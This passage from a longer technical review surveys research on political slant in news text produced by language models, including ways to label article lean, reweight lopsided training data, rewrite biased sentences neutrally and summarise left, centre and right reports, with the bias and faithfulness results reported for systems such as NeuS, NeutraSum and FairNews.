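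Large language models can label articles without being trained on outlet ratings, but they also make errors. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) compared several models with human annotators. GPT's labels matched people's most closely, but models and people still differed systematically in what they labelled as slanted. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) cites an experiment in which the label for a phrase's tone changed when the researchers replaced only the political target. A developer can run the same check by swapping the parties' names in a sample of articles. Errors can also be more common on one side of the spectrum. On the articles rated by experts, Ceron and colleagues' labelling system found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If a developer balanced a collection with those labels, the part labelled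 neutral would still contain many left-leaning articles.

### Rating articles and mapping phrases

The Media Bias Detector, from the University of Pennsylvania, rates individual articles instead of giving each outlet a fixed label. Wang and colleagues describe how it uses language models to record the topic, tone, facts and political lean of each day's top stories from ten large American publishers. Lean is how closely an article matches the views and concerns of Republicans or Democrats. The models rate tone separately because a gloomy report about the economy isn't necessarily partisan. The website shows averages for each publisher, which users can break down by topic.

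People check the results by reviewing the model's answers instead of labelling the articles independently. Wang and colleagues chose this method because reasonable people often disagree about an article's lean. Reviewers can catch obvious mistakes, but they may accept a plausible answer because they see it first, so a subtle slant in the model could go unnoticed. PennMAP, the project behind the tool, doesn't rank publishers by bias or claim to know the truth, arguing that judgements about bias are themselves biased.

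Ratings of this kind are useful for building a training collection because a developer could include the Wall Street Journal's immigration coverage among the right-leaning articles and its environmental coverage elsewhere. The tool also measures how much each publisher covers a topic, which a rating of a single article cannot show. However, its scale runs between two American parties, so developers in another country would need a new definition of lean.

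In *Machine-Learning media bias*, D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021) tried to do without human ratings. They downloaded about three million articles published by 100 news sources in 2019 and 2020, and analysed the roughly 779,000 on their chosen topics. After removing direct quotations, they selected the phrases whose frequency differed most between newspapers. In articles on Black Lives Matter, for example, the right-wing site PJ Media used "riots" 0.97 times per article and the New York Times 0.02 times.

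For each topic, they put the counts in a table with a row for every phrase and a column for every newspaper. They then gave each phrase i and each newspaper j a few coordinates, U and V, and usually modelled the expected count as

exp(Σₖ wₖ Uᵢₖ Vⱼₖ)

where w is the importance of each coordinate k. A computer searched for the values that made the observed counts most likely. The first coordinate mostly reflects that some phrases are common and some newspapers publish a lot. The next two form a map, on which newspapers with similar vocabulary are close together.

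On topics such as abortion and guns, one axis of the map largely matched existing left-right ratings, although the calculation hadn't used them. On military spending and Venezuela, a second axis, which D'Alonzo and Tegmark call establishment bias, separated newspapers that tend to accept the claims of governments and large companies from those that challenge them. The left-wing site Canary used "military industrial complex" 0.92 times per article on military spending and the American Conservative used it 0.27 times. Fox and CNN, which were close together on this topic, almost never used it. Training data with equal amounts of CNN and Fox could therefore look balanced from left to right but contain hardly any criticism of military spending.

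The method has trouble with phrases that people use both to praise and to attack. It placed the socialist magazine Jacobin on the right because Jacobin often writes about "socialism", a word that right-leaning outlets use mainly as a criticism. Averages can also hide differences between topics. The American Conservative leaned right on abortion and immigration but left on foreign intervention, so its overall position was close to neutral. The method also relies on human judgement, since the researchers removed unsuitable phrases by hand. For building a training collection, the map is most useful for finding dimensions that left-right labels miss.

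### Weighting a lopsided collection

Even with good labels, a developer still has to decide how much text from each group to use. The size of the imbalance depends on how it is measured, and different measures would lead to very different corrections. In RefinedWeb, the collection behind the Falcon 2 model, Ceron and colleagues found 2.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one when they judged all the text. When they counted only slanted documents from the 94 news outlets and sorted them by outlet, the ratio was about six to one.

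Suppose a developer has 1,200 articles after removing duplicates, of which 600 are left-leaning, 360 are centrist and 240 are right-leaning, and wants a training set of the same size. Equal shares would give each group 400 articles. Weighting by audience would match each group's share of the set to its share of news readers, assumed here to be 30% for the left, 20% for the centre and 50% for the right. Weighting by reliability would drop outlets with poor accuracy records, assumed here to remove 120 left-leaning and 120 right-leaning articles, and then scale up the rest.

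| Weighting | Left/centre/right places | Articles discarded | Average uses of each remaining article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 400/400/400 | 200 left | Left 1, centre 1.11, right 1.67 |
| Audience | 360/240/600 | 240 left, 120 centre | Left 1, centre 1, right 2.5 |
| Reliability | 600/450/150 | 120 left, 120 right | 1.25 in every group |

With equal shares, the developer discards a third of the left-leaning articles and repeats many of the right-leaning ones. Repetition adds no new arguments or facts, and a model trained on the same article many times may memorise its wording. The developer could avoid repetition by using 240 articles from each group, but would then discard 480 of the 1,200.

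Weighting articles by audience can make the repetition much worse, because a few outlets have most of the readers. If one outlet published 40 of the right-leaning articles and has 60% of the right's audience, those 40 articles must fill 360 places, so each appears nine times. The model would learn that outlet's style more than the right's arguments. An outlet's popularity is also a poor reason to train a model to treat its account of events as normal.

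Reliability weighting discards the same number of articles from each side, but this is half of the right's articles and only a fifth of the left's, so the ratio of left to right articles rises from 2.5 to 4. If the judgements of accuracy are sound, the weighting has worked as intended. But if a classifier makes those judgements, it may be stricter with one side, as Feng and colleagues' partisan misinformation detectors were.

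For a model that will write news, the best compromise is probably to remove unreliable articles first, judging each article as well as its outlet, and then balance the rest within each topic. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and housing, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. Training data with equal numbers of left and right articles overall could therefore still contain mainly one side's arguments on taxes. In the example, equal shares after the reliability check would require using each of the 120 remaining right-leaning articles more than three times, so collecting more would be better.

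### What balanced data can correct

Balanced data can make up for a shortage of text from one side. A model trained on few nationalist manifestos or conservative arguments about taxation will probably predict and summarise them better after training on more. It should also become less likely to treat one side's vocabulary as the normal way to describe an issue. Feng and colleagues showed that data can cause such changes, but their models were small and old, and they tested questionnaire answers and classifiers, not news articles. Ceron and colleagues studied larger collections but left the effect of changing the data to future work. They don't recommend equal balance as a remedy, because giving every opinion the same chance would include defences of Nazism. They ask developers to document what their data contain.

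Later training can undo the balance. In OLMo 3's lopsided preference data, the gap between the two sides was only about 3,300 documents, so a developer could close it with far less text than a pretraining collection would need. But each example pairs a better answer with a worse one, so the developer would also have to check which side's answers the graders preferred. Reward models, which score answers during post-training, can add their own slant.

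Even perfectly balanced data would not make each generated article neutral, because a language model learns the range of its training texts and not only their average. Suppose half of the articles about the border say "undocumented immigrants" and half say "illegal immigrants". The model learns both terms, and the wording of a request influences which one it uses. If the request has no political wording, the model might write half of its articles in each style, and every one of them would be slanted. A developer who wants neutral articles also has to train the model on neutral examples, and the left- and right-leaning articles can't serve that purpose without rewriting.

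## Separating reported fact from opinion

Removing the opinion from slanted articles while keeping the facts is one way to get neutral examples. A news service can edit articles that a model has already written in the same way. Current systems can usually remove a loaded word when given the sentence that contains it, but they are much worse at finding and correcting slant across a whole article.

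Suppose an article about the census says, "Officials finally admitted on Monday that the disastrous question will scare off 600,000 households." A system would treat this sentence in four steps:

1. Find the opinion. "Finally", "admitted", "disastrous" and "scare off" all express or imply a judgement.
2. Attribute the claims. The estimate comes from the officials, so the sentence should present it as theirs.
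3. Replace the loaded words with plain ones, or delete them.
4. Check that the actors, events and numbers are still the same.

Replacing "admitted" with "said" might produce "Officials said on Monday that they expect the question to deter 600,000 households." This is calmer but may be less informative. "Admitted" implies that the estimate is true and that the officials had been reluctant to give it. If both are well established, "said" leaves out something readers should know.

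### Finding the opinion

Software that reads one sentence at a time misses most slant. Fan and colleagues trained BERT on news articles they had annotated by hand. It found 43% of the sentences with informational bias, and 44% of its flags were correct. For lexical bias, it found 39% of the sentences, and 29% of its flags were correct.

Some sentences are slanted only because of what surrounds them. In *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph*, Lei and Huang (2024) give the example of an article about Donald Trump dropping plans to moderate a debate because, he said, he wanted to keep the right to run for president as an independent. The article then mentions that he had considered running several times since the 1980s and had always decided against it. That sentence looks factual, but next to Trump's explanation it suggests that he wasn't serious. Lei and Huang had their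 detector map how the events in an article are related, which improved its F1 score by 5.78% on Fan and colleagues' articles and by 12.86% on a smaller collection. The F1 score combines the share of biased sentences found with the share of flags that are correct.

General-purpose language models have a different weakness. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave three models, all now old, Wikipedia's neutrality rules and asked them to label sentences as neutral or biased. The best result was 64% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The models often just looked for strongly subjective words. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and GPT-4 flagged it for stating an opinion as a fact. The sentence attributed the opinion correctly, so GPT-4 failed at the second step, working out who was speaking.

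### Learning from Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia's editors have removed opinion from articles by hand for many years, and the site keeps every version. For *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) extracted about 180,000 pairs of sentences, before and after editing, from 423,823 revisions that editors had justified by the neutrality policy. In a sample of 500 pairs, 58% of the edits changed subjective wording, such as replacing "pilfered from" with "based on". Another 25% changed words that make a claim seem more or less certain, as when "revealing a vast world conspiracy" became "alleging a vast world conspiracy".

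The researchers built two systems from this data. One has a detector that estimates the probability p that each word needs changing, and an editing model that represents each word as a list of numbers, h. The system adds a second list, v, which it has learned in training, in proportion to that probability:

h′ = h + p · v

A word with a probability of 0.9 receives most of v, which prompts the editing model to change it, while a word with a probability of 0.05 receives very little, so the model tends to copy it. A human editor can also set the probabilities to choose which words the system changes. The other system detects and rewrites in a single step, which makes it simpler to train but harder to inspect or correct.

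Both systems were trained only on single-word edits, which made up about a quarter of all the edits. On 1,000 test sentences, they produced exactly the same sentence as the Wikipedia editor 46% and 45% of the time. Exact matching undercounts their successes, because about two fifths of the mismatches in a sample of 50 were acceptable alternatives.

Paid online raters judged the two-part system's versions of partisan news headlines less biased by 0.51 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the change in meaning 1.17 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different). The one-step system removed less bias (0.39) and changed the meaning less (0.75). Some change in meaning may be unavoidable, since the Wikipedia editors' edits scored 1.13.

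The system's errors are more worrying for news than its averages. In a passage from a partisan book or magazine, it changed "activists" who had filed a lawsuit to "critics". It replaced "exploitation" in a man's "exploitation of leased labor" with "actions", while the Wikipedia editor had chosen "use". When the researchers told it to replace "massacre" in "the Lapa massacre", it wrote "the Lapa incident", which leaves out that people died.

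### Softening news articles

Two systems from Dartmouth College learned from news instead of Wikipedia. In *Political Depolarization of News Articles Using Attribute-aware Word Embeddings* (2021), Liu, Wang and colleagues used about 360,000 articles to compare how liberal, neutral and conservative outlets use each word on a given topic. Their software treats a word as polarised if these groups use it very differently. It then looks for words that neutral outlets use in a similar way, and chooses replacements that reduce the polarisation and keep the text fluent.

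Based on feedback from 161 testers, the software succeeded on 78.3% of paragraphs when it worked alone, and on 90.1% when a person chose among its suggestions. About 81% of the testers agreed that it preserved the content well. But in the researchers' own example, a report that the Border Patrol had arrested "ten illegal aliens" becomes one about "ten immigrants". The new version leaves out their legal status, which was probably the reason for the arrests.

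The other system rewrites whole sentences and can also turn a liberal text conservative, or the reverse. Liu, Jia and Vosoughi (2021) describe it in *A Transformer-based Framework for Neutralizing and Reversing the Political Polarity of News*. The system finds the sentences that most influence how a classifier labels an article's politics and rewrites only those. A separate classifier labelled about 60% of the neutralised headlines as neutral. For full articles, the share was 53% for originally liberal ones and 43% for originally conservative ones.

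In a test with 152 people, 86% agreed that the neutralised versions were less biased when they saw both versions together. When they rated each version separately, the average ratings changed only slightly, and none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. The system also changed some facts. It turned "Senate approves budget in crucial step for Trump's tax overhaul" into "Senate narrowly approves budget, paving way for tax reform". The original headline doesn't mention a narrow vote, and "reform" is more flattering than "overhaul".

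The designers of both systems wanted to keep the author's political view and soften only its expression, so a rewritten editorial would still be an editorial. They acknowledge that the sentence-rewriting system may still change the underlying message, since that message may depend on the author's exact words.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* that the sentence-rewriting system learns what counts as neutral from outlets rated as centre, which can be biased too.

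### Language models as editors

Large language models write more fluently than these older systems, but they change more than they need to. Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 neutralise 200 sentences that Wikipedia editors had already corrected. It removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it removed. In one case, the editor deleted only "unfortunately", while GPT-4 deleted it and made many other changes. Telling the model to make only necessary edits helped, but it then missed more of the words that the editors had removed.

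Nevertheless, when 147 ordinary American readers compared the model's versions with the editors', they chose the model's as more neutral about 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the model's improvements to grammar and style influenced this judgement. A newsroom would also have to check every added word, because the model might have invented something.

Tools that rewrite biased news can also invent content. Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026), in *UnBias-Plus*, trained two small Qwen models to mark biased phrases, explain the problem and suggest a neutral version. They tested the models on 350 sentences from BABE, a collection of news sentences labelled for bias, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The larger model removed 61% of the bias and invented content in 3.6% of cases. The smaller one found more of the biased words (85%, compared with 71%), but it invented content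 in 5.3% of cases and interfered more with sentences that were already neutral. Even at the 3.6% rate, a service that edited 10,000 passages a day would publish about 360 with invented content unless someone caught them. They present the tool as an assistant for human reviewers, not a final authority on neutrality.

*AutoJourn* (2026) describes a similar system for articles written by AI. One model flags biased sentences, another rewrites them, and the reader can compare the two versions. The detector was trained on BABE, whose annotators judged each sentence without seeing the rest of the article, so it is unlikely to have learned to recognise a sentence like the one about Trump's earlier decisions not to run.

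Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, tested whether models can undo slant when the researcher knows exactly what it consists of. A language model added slant to 60 news articles without changing the facts. In each version, it either used loaded words, changed which people the sentences presented as acting, or moved information up or down the article. It also varied the strength of the slant, producing 540 versions with a record of every edit. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi (a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) then had to describe the slant and write a neutral version.

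The models scored about 0.84 out of 1 for keeping the facts, but they reversed only 4.4 to 6.8% of the edits. Even when a model had correctly identified the type and direction of the slant, it reversed just 7.1%. Changes to the order of information were the hardest to undo, and the models reversed 1.2 to 3.8% of them. Letting the models reason at length before answering made no consistent difference.

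These results look far worse than GPT-4's 79% on Wikipedia, partly because the tasks differ. GPT-4 was given a single sentence already identified as biased, while the newer models had to find a few edits in an article of about 200 words. The scoring may also be too strict. A rewrite can neutralise a loaded word without restoring the original one, and Liu doesn't explain how the score treats such cases. The low figure for information order is more convincing, because rewriting an article sentence by sentence leaves the order unchanged.

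A single neutrality score would hide these differences. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) uses a scoring guide that rates Wikipedia rewrites separately on how well they remove bias and how well they preserve facts. A rewrite fails if it replaces one neutrality problem with another that is about as serious.

### A story as a graph of events

A system can also extract what happened and write a new text from that. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, extended their earlier event maps to several articles about the same story. Software first marks the words that refer to events, such as "blocked" or "denied", and labels any moral judgement expressed about an event, such as fairness, harm or betrayal. Within each article, it then connects mentions of the same event, events that follow or cause each other, and events that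 are part of a larger one. It also links mentions of the same event across articles. A language model receives a table of events, a table of relations and a numerical summary of the whole map.

The graph separates events that all outlets report from those that only one reports, and shows where an outlet has added a moral judgement. Lei and Huang tested it on news stories that AllSides had collected from left, centre and right outlets. Human raters scored each summary from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

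| System | Free of lexical bias | Free of informational bias | Free of invented content | Content recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 83 | 85 | 68 | 74 |
| Llama 2 with graph | 91 | 90 | 84 | 87 |
| GPT-4 | 81 | 79 | 90 | 97 |

The graph improved Llama 2 on every measure, including informational bias, which systems that only replace words can't address. GPT-4 without the graph was the most accurate and complete of the three but also the most biased. Both models are old, so the comparison is better evidence that the graph helps than of how a current model would do without it.

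One of Lei and Huang's examples concerns a court ruling on President Trump's 2017 travel ban. Without the graph, Llama 2 repeated the left-leaning article's statement that Trump had challenged a constitutional check on his power. With the graph, it dropped this statement and added that a court had refused to reinstate the ban. Lei and Huang also count the first summary's "federal judge in Seattle" as an invention, because the articles placed the court in San Francisco. But a judge in Seattle had blocked the ban, and an appeals court in San Francisco then refused to restore it. The graph-based summary uses more neutral language but wrongly attributes both decisions to the same court.

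Lei and Huang acknowledge that the software makes mistakes when an article only implies how events are related. An event that only one outlet reports may also be the most important one, if that outlet found something the others missed. A system should therefore treat such an event as a reason to check further, not as a sign of bias.

### The Portland headlines

In August 2020, a right-wing demonstrator was shot dead in Portland, Oregon. Days later, police killed the suspect, Michael Reinoehl, while trying to arrest him. *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) compares three outlets' headlines with the title AllSides wrote for the story.

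| Source | The accused man | The man who died in Portland | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "Suspect" | "Right-wing protester" | The suspect was "fatally shot during arrest" |
| Centre | "Suspect" | Mentioned only through "Patriot Prayer Shooting" | Police killed the suspect |
| Right | "Antifa-supporting gunman" | "Victim" | Police say he appeared to target the victim |
| AllSides | Named, with no label | "Right-wing demonstrator" | Police say he appeared to target the demonstrator |

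Lee and colleagues use "suspect" and "gunman", and "protester" and "victim", as examples of lexical bias, but the words in each pair also make different claims. "Gunman" asserts that Reinoehl fired the shot, and he died before any court could decide whether he did. "Victim" suggests that the killing was wrongful, while "protester" only describes what the man who was killed had been doing. "Suspect" and "protester" are the safest choices because they claim the least.

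The only event in all four headlines is the Portland shooting, which was old news. A headline based on the shooting alone, such as "Man dies in Portland shooting", would leave out everything new. The system has to choose between the suspect's death and the police account of what he did. If it chooses the death, a reasonable headline is "Police kill suspect in fatal shooting of right-wing demonstrator in Portland".

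This headline contains no loaded words, but it still reflects other choices. It gives the dead demonstrator's politics but not the suspect's, as the left-leaning headline did. The right-leaning headline did the opposite. Including both would suggest a political motive, though leaving both out could hide one. "Police kill suspect" also makes clear who fired, which "fatally shot during arrest" does not. An editor could add that, according to police, Reinoehl appeared to target the demonstrator. But readers might take this as a justification for killing Reinoehl, and the claim would come from the police, who had an interest in how the public saw his death.

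A system that received only the right-leaning headline might produce "Suspect in Portland shooting appeared to target man, police say". The wording is neutral, but readers wouldn't learn that police had killed the suspect. Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Constructing Political Coordinates* to systems that neutralise language, including Liu, Jia and Vosoughi's. They add that the order of the facts can also carry slant.

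### Disputed words and justified judgements

Sometimes no plain word is acceptable to both sides. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe replacing "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants" as a way to soften the tone without changing the message. But many supporters of strict enforcement consider "undocumented" a euphemism, and many opponents consider "illegal" an insult. "Immigrants" avoids the dispute but leaves out legal status. A writer can often describe the particular case instead, such as "ten people who had crossed the border without permission", but only if the source contains that detail.

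Other judgements are correct. If soldiers shot dozens of unarmed people, "massacre" is an accurate description, and "incident" sounds more neutral but misleads readers. Pryzant and colleagues accept this criticism of their own method, which would replace "exposed" with "described" in a headline about a politician whether or not the accusation was true. They suggest combining neutral rewriting with fact-checking to detect when an apparently subjective word rests on an established fact.

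Attribution can mislead in the same way. In one of Ashkinaze and colleagues' examples, a Wikipedia article stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. GPT-4 changed this to "claims to treat", which the researchers thought followed the neutrality policy better than the human editor's "treats". But the same change to a sentence about a hospital that treats pneumonia with antibiotics would cast doubt on something well established. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should avoid stating opinions as facts or facts as opinions. The training pairs teach a system to remove judgements but contain no evidence about whether a particular judgement is true.

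A news system could therefore attribute a claim when it is disputed or rests on a single source with a stake in it, and state the claim directly when independent evidence has settled it. In the census example, "officials said" is right if the 600,000 figure is only their estimate. If several independent studies have found about the same number, the article should say so. The system can't determine which case applies from the wording of one article, and rewriting that article can't add studies it doesn't mention.

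## Combining left, centre and right reports into one summary

A system that reads several articles about the same event can include a fact that one of them leaves out, and it can compare how each side describes what happened. Much of the research on this task uses one American dataset and the measure of bias that came with it. The measure counts emotional words, so a summary can get a perfect score and still omit one side's case.

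### NeuS

AllSides publishes sets of three articles on the same event, one each from a left, a centre and a right outlet. Its editors add a title and a short summary that are meant to be neutral. Lee and colleagues downloaded 3,564 of these sets, kept 1,188 for testing, and used the rest to train a system, NeuS, to produce the editors' title and summary from the three articles. Most of the stories concern American politics, and in the published examples each "article" is an extract of a few sentences.

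NeuS starts from BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training takes three steps for each story:

1. The researchers join the three titles and articles into one text, with markers to show where each begins.
2. They shuffle the order of the left, centre and right articles, so that the model can't learn to rely on a position.
3. The model writes a neutral title and then the summary, and training makes the editors' own words more likely.

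The model generates each word based on the ones before it, so the title influences the summary. Lee and colleagues added the title step because they noticed that slanted articles usually have slanted titles.

### Counting emotional words

To measure bias, Lee and colleagues look for emotional words that the editors' summary does without. They use a list of about 20,000 English words with scores from 0 to 1 for valence (how positive the word is) and arousal (how intense it is). As *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) explains, the scores come from people who saw four words at a time and picked the highest and the lowest on each scale. The measure has four steps:

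1. Drop every word that also appears in the editors' summary.
2. Of the remaining words, keep those with a valence above 0.65 (clearly positive) or below 0.35 (clearly negative).
3. Add up their arousal scores.
4. Average the totals over all the test stories.

Suppose the editors wrote "The law allows citizens to sue abortion providers", and the system wrote "The controversial law, a blow to abortion providers, allows citizens to sue them". The first step removes the words the editors also used, which leaves "controversial", "a", "blow" and "them". Of these, only "controversial" (valence 0.27) and "blow" (0.32) are clearly positive or negative. Their arousal scores are 0.89 and 0.75, so the sentence scores 1.64. Without the first step, "allows" and "sue" would have added another 1.16, and the measure would have penalised the summary for describing an unpleasant event.

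In a check on 50 pairs of summaries, the measure agreed with human judges 80% of the time about which summary was more biased. Three graduate students from outside the United States, who said they had no leaning in American politics, judged each pair. They are unlikely to favour a side, but they may miss wording that an American would recognise as partisan.

The cut-offs exclude some loaded words, such as "stalled", which has a valence of 0.37 and so adds nothing to the score. The measure also needs a summary written by editors, so it can't score a new story. The word list has automatic translations into more than 100 languages, according to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), but editors would still have to write neutral summaries in each language.

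### A calmer summary with the wrong committee

Lee and colleagues compared NeuS with ordinary summarisers. To measure faithfulness, they used software that answers the same questions from the summary and from the sources and checks whether the answers agree.

| Text | Bias score (lower is better) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Source articles | 10.40 | – |
| BART trained to summarise several articles | 8.61 | 21.06% |
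| LexRank, which copies representative sentences | 4.76 | 53.44% |
| BART trained to summarise one article | 3.32 | 58.03% |
| NeuS without the title step | 2.85 | 58.50% |
| NeuS with the title step | 2.53 | 45.95% |

The model in the second row did surprisingly badly, given that it had trained on the most similar task. The main reason was that it made things up, which can add slant that none of the sources contained. For example, one source reported that President Trump had called a BuzzFeed story "phony". The summary added that he had attacked a "dishonest" news outlet and complained in a tweet that people wanted him to look as if he was hiding something.

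The title step lowered the bias score slightly but also reduced faithfulness by more than 12 percentage points. Part of that drop came from less copying. Without the title step, NeuS often copied whole sentences, which always agree with their source even when they are slanted. For a story about House Democrats requesting documents from people close to Trump, it repeated the right-leaning article's remark that the Russia investigation was "a waste of time and taxpayer money".

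With the title step, the summary of the same story was calm and relevant, but it attributed the request to the House Intelligence Committee, while the left-leaning article had named the Judiciary Committee. The bias score can't detect this error because a committee's name is not an emotional word.

The large fall from 10.40 is also partly due to length. The measure adds up arousal scores without dividing by the number of words, so a longer text, such as a summary that covers more of the story, will usually score higher. This probably explains much of why GPT-4 scored 5.34, more than twice as high as NeuS, when Lei and Huang later asked it simply to summarise the articles. But on their human raters' 100-point scales, NeuS was only 5 points better than GPT-4 at avoiding loaded language and 29 points worse at recovering the articles' content.

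### A perfect score with one side missing

In October 2019, the State Department stopped Gordon Sondland, the US ambassador to the European Union, from testifying in the impeachment inquiry into Trump. NeuS's summary includes the Democrats' accusation that the administration was blocking witnesses, but not Trump's defence that Sondland would have faced a "kangaroo court". The version without the title step includes his defence, quoting him at length, but leaves out the accusation.

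The bias measure can't detect either omission. For example, this summary gives only Trump's view: "The State Department has blocked Gordon Sondland from testifying, and President Trump has dismissed the deposition as a kangaroo court." It still scores 0, the best possible, because every word also appears in the editors' summary and the measure's first step removes all such words.

Lee and colleagues also report the share of the editors' words that each summary contains, which was 36% for NeuS. A low share can mean that something is missing, but it doesn't show which side's points were left out. The editors leave things out too. In the story about the document requests, their summary omits the right-leaning article's argument that Democrats were starting a new investigation because the last one had not found what they wanted. The editors may have had a good reason, since the article presented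 this as its own opinion. But a model trained on such summaries learns to make the same choices as the editors, and it scores higher on this measure when it does.

Lei and Huang therefore added a separate automatic score for informational bias, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored 77 when told only to summarise the articles, 44 when the prompt included one example of a neutral summary, and 32 when the prompt also told it to map the events first. The example accounted for about three quarters of the improvement, both on this score and on the score for emotional words. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but an example is so easy to add that a developer should try it before building anything more complicated.

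### NeutraSum

NeuS learns to be neutral only by imitating the editors' summaries. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, by Liu and colleagues, presents NeutraSum, which also uses partisan articles as examples of what to avoid. NeutraSum trains BART on the AllSides sets and adds left- and right-leaning articles from another collection.

The training compares texts by the lists of numbers that represent them. Let L be the story's similarity to the left-leaning articles, R its similarity to the right-leaning ones, and N its similarity to the editors' summary. Training penalises the model for departing from the editors' words, as before, and adds two more penalties:

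Equal distance: |L − R|

Contrast: −ln( e^(N/τ) / (e^(L/τ) + e^(R/τ) + e^(N/τ)) )

Here τ controls how sensitive the second penalty is to differences in similarity. The first penalty is zero when the story is equally similar to both sides, even if it closely resembles both. The second penalty therefore pushes the story towards the neutral summary and away from both partisan groups. For example, if L is 0.6, R is 0.4, N is 0.8 and τ is 1, the penalties are 0.20 and 0.91. If training changes the similarities to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the penalties fall to 0 and 0.74.

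The design has two weaknesses. First, only two left-leaning and two right-leaning articles accompany each story in training, and they can be about unrelated events. If both left-leaning ones happen to be about abortion, a story about abortion may seem left-leaning because of its topic. Second, the equations apply the two new penalties to the model's internal representation of the source articles, not to the finished summary, so the penalties don't directly control which facts the summary keeps.

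NeutraSum's gains were small. Liu and colleagues had a language model pick out the words in each summary that express an attitude, then scored them with the same word list. Average arousal was 2.44 for the source articles, 1.81 for NeuS, 1.72 for NeutraSum and 1.48 for the editors' summaries. NeutraSum closed about a quarter of the gap between NeuS and the editors. Leaving out either of the two new penalties raised NeutraSum's score only to 1.74 or 1.77, and Liu and colleagues don't test whether differences this small could be due to chance.

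NeutraSum's summaries also contained 53% of the editors' words, far more than NeuS's summaries did. But the researchers had set a minimum length for NeutraSum's summaries, and longer summaries tend to contain more of any reference text.

Liu and colleagues gave the three parts of the training equal weight because this setting came closest to the centre on the Political Compass. That is a weak basis, since random answers also look centrist on that test and a summariser doesn't need to answer questionnaires. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't assess attitudes to a specific event, and that emotion and political slant have no clear relationship. Their own comparison of outlets supports the second point. The average arousal score was 7.52 for left-leaning articles, 7.42 for right-leaning ones and 7.29 for centre ones, and only the difference between left and centre was statistically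 significant.

One of their examples is a story about a court that left a Texas abortion ban in force. NeutraSum's summary ends with the claim that supporters consider the law necessary to protect women's health, "while opponents say it does not go far enough". Neither side's view appears in the source extracts printed beside the summary, and the second makes little sense, because people who oppose an abortion ban usually think it goes too far. Liu and colleagues present the ending as a neutral account of both sides' attitudes. It looks balanced because each side gets a clause, but the system appears to have invented the content.

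### FairNews

*When Bigger Isn't Better* tests general-purpose models on complete articles. Its dataset, FairNews, contains 742 articles on 181 events, with at least one article from a left, a centre and a right outlet for each event. The researchers had 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarise every event, using a prompt that didn't mention fairness. They then applied five measures:

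- the share of sentences with a neutral tone
- the gap between the most and the least represented political side (equal fairness)
- the distance between the summary's political shares and those of its sources (proportional fairness)
- the share of the people, organisations and other names in the sources that the summary mentions
- the difference in tone towards the two most frequent names between the summary and the sources

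Mid-sized models often did best. The table compares a mid-sized model from each family with the largest model in that family. Higher is better for neutral sentences and names kept, and lower is better for the other three measures.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Neutral sentences | Gap between sides | Distance from sources | Names kept | Difference in tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12) | 49% | 0.48 | 0.54 | 10.3% | 0.287 |
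| Gemma 3 (27) | 45% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 9.1% | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 (8) | 44% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 0.287 |
| Llama 3 (70) | 42% | 0.61 | 0.42 | 6.7% | 0.309 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 41% | 0.55 | 0.47 | 9.3% | 0.282 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 53% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 8.0% | 0.297 |

The smaller Llama did better than the larger one on all five measures, and the smaller Gemma did better on four. The largest Qwen had the smallest gap between the sides but departed furthest from the sources' proportions, so whether it was the fairest Qwen depends on the definition of fairness. These results show that a bigger model isn't automatically fairer, but they don't establish which size is best. All three families are now old, and the study included no commercial models.

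The order of the articles did not significantly affect fairness in any of 195 comparisons, so NeuS's shuffling may be unnecessary for these models.

### Does the centre disappear?

When an event has equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, each side should get about a third of the summary. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, the centre's share ranged from 4% to 22%, depending on the model. The right's share was above a third for every model and reached 66% for the largest Gemma. The left's share was larger than the right's only for the smallest Gemma, the smallest Qwen and, by less than a percentage point, the second-smallest Qwen.

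The classifier behind these shares was trained on Baly and colleagues' articles, so it probably relies partly on publisher cues, which a machine-written summary mostly lacks. FairNews also labels each source article with its outlet's rating, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the researchers took the sources' shares from outlet ratings but the summaries' shares from the classifier. If the classifier rarely labels text "centre", summaries will appear to neglect the centre even if they copy the centre article word for word. The researchers could test for this by running the classifier on the source articles.

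It is also unclear what makes a sentence right-leaning. In one printed example, the right's share of a summary is 56%, and the sentences listed under that share mostly report that Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani raised the possibility of pardons and criticised a judge. A neutral report will contain many such sentences if Giuliani did most of the talking that day.

A different scorer gave almost the opposite result. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had language models summarise 1,000 articles, one at a time, and used Gemini 3 Pro to label the summaries. When a label differed from the intended one, it was usually "centre". Of the summaries requested as centrist, 89% to 97% got that label, depending on the model.

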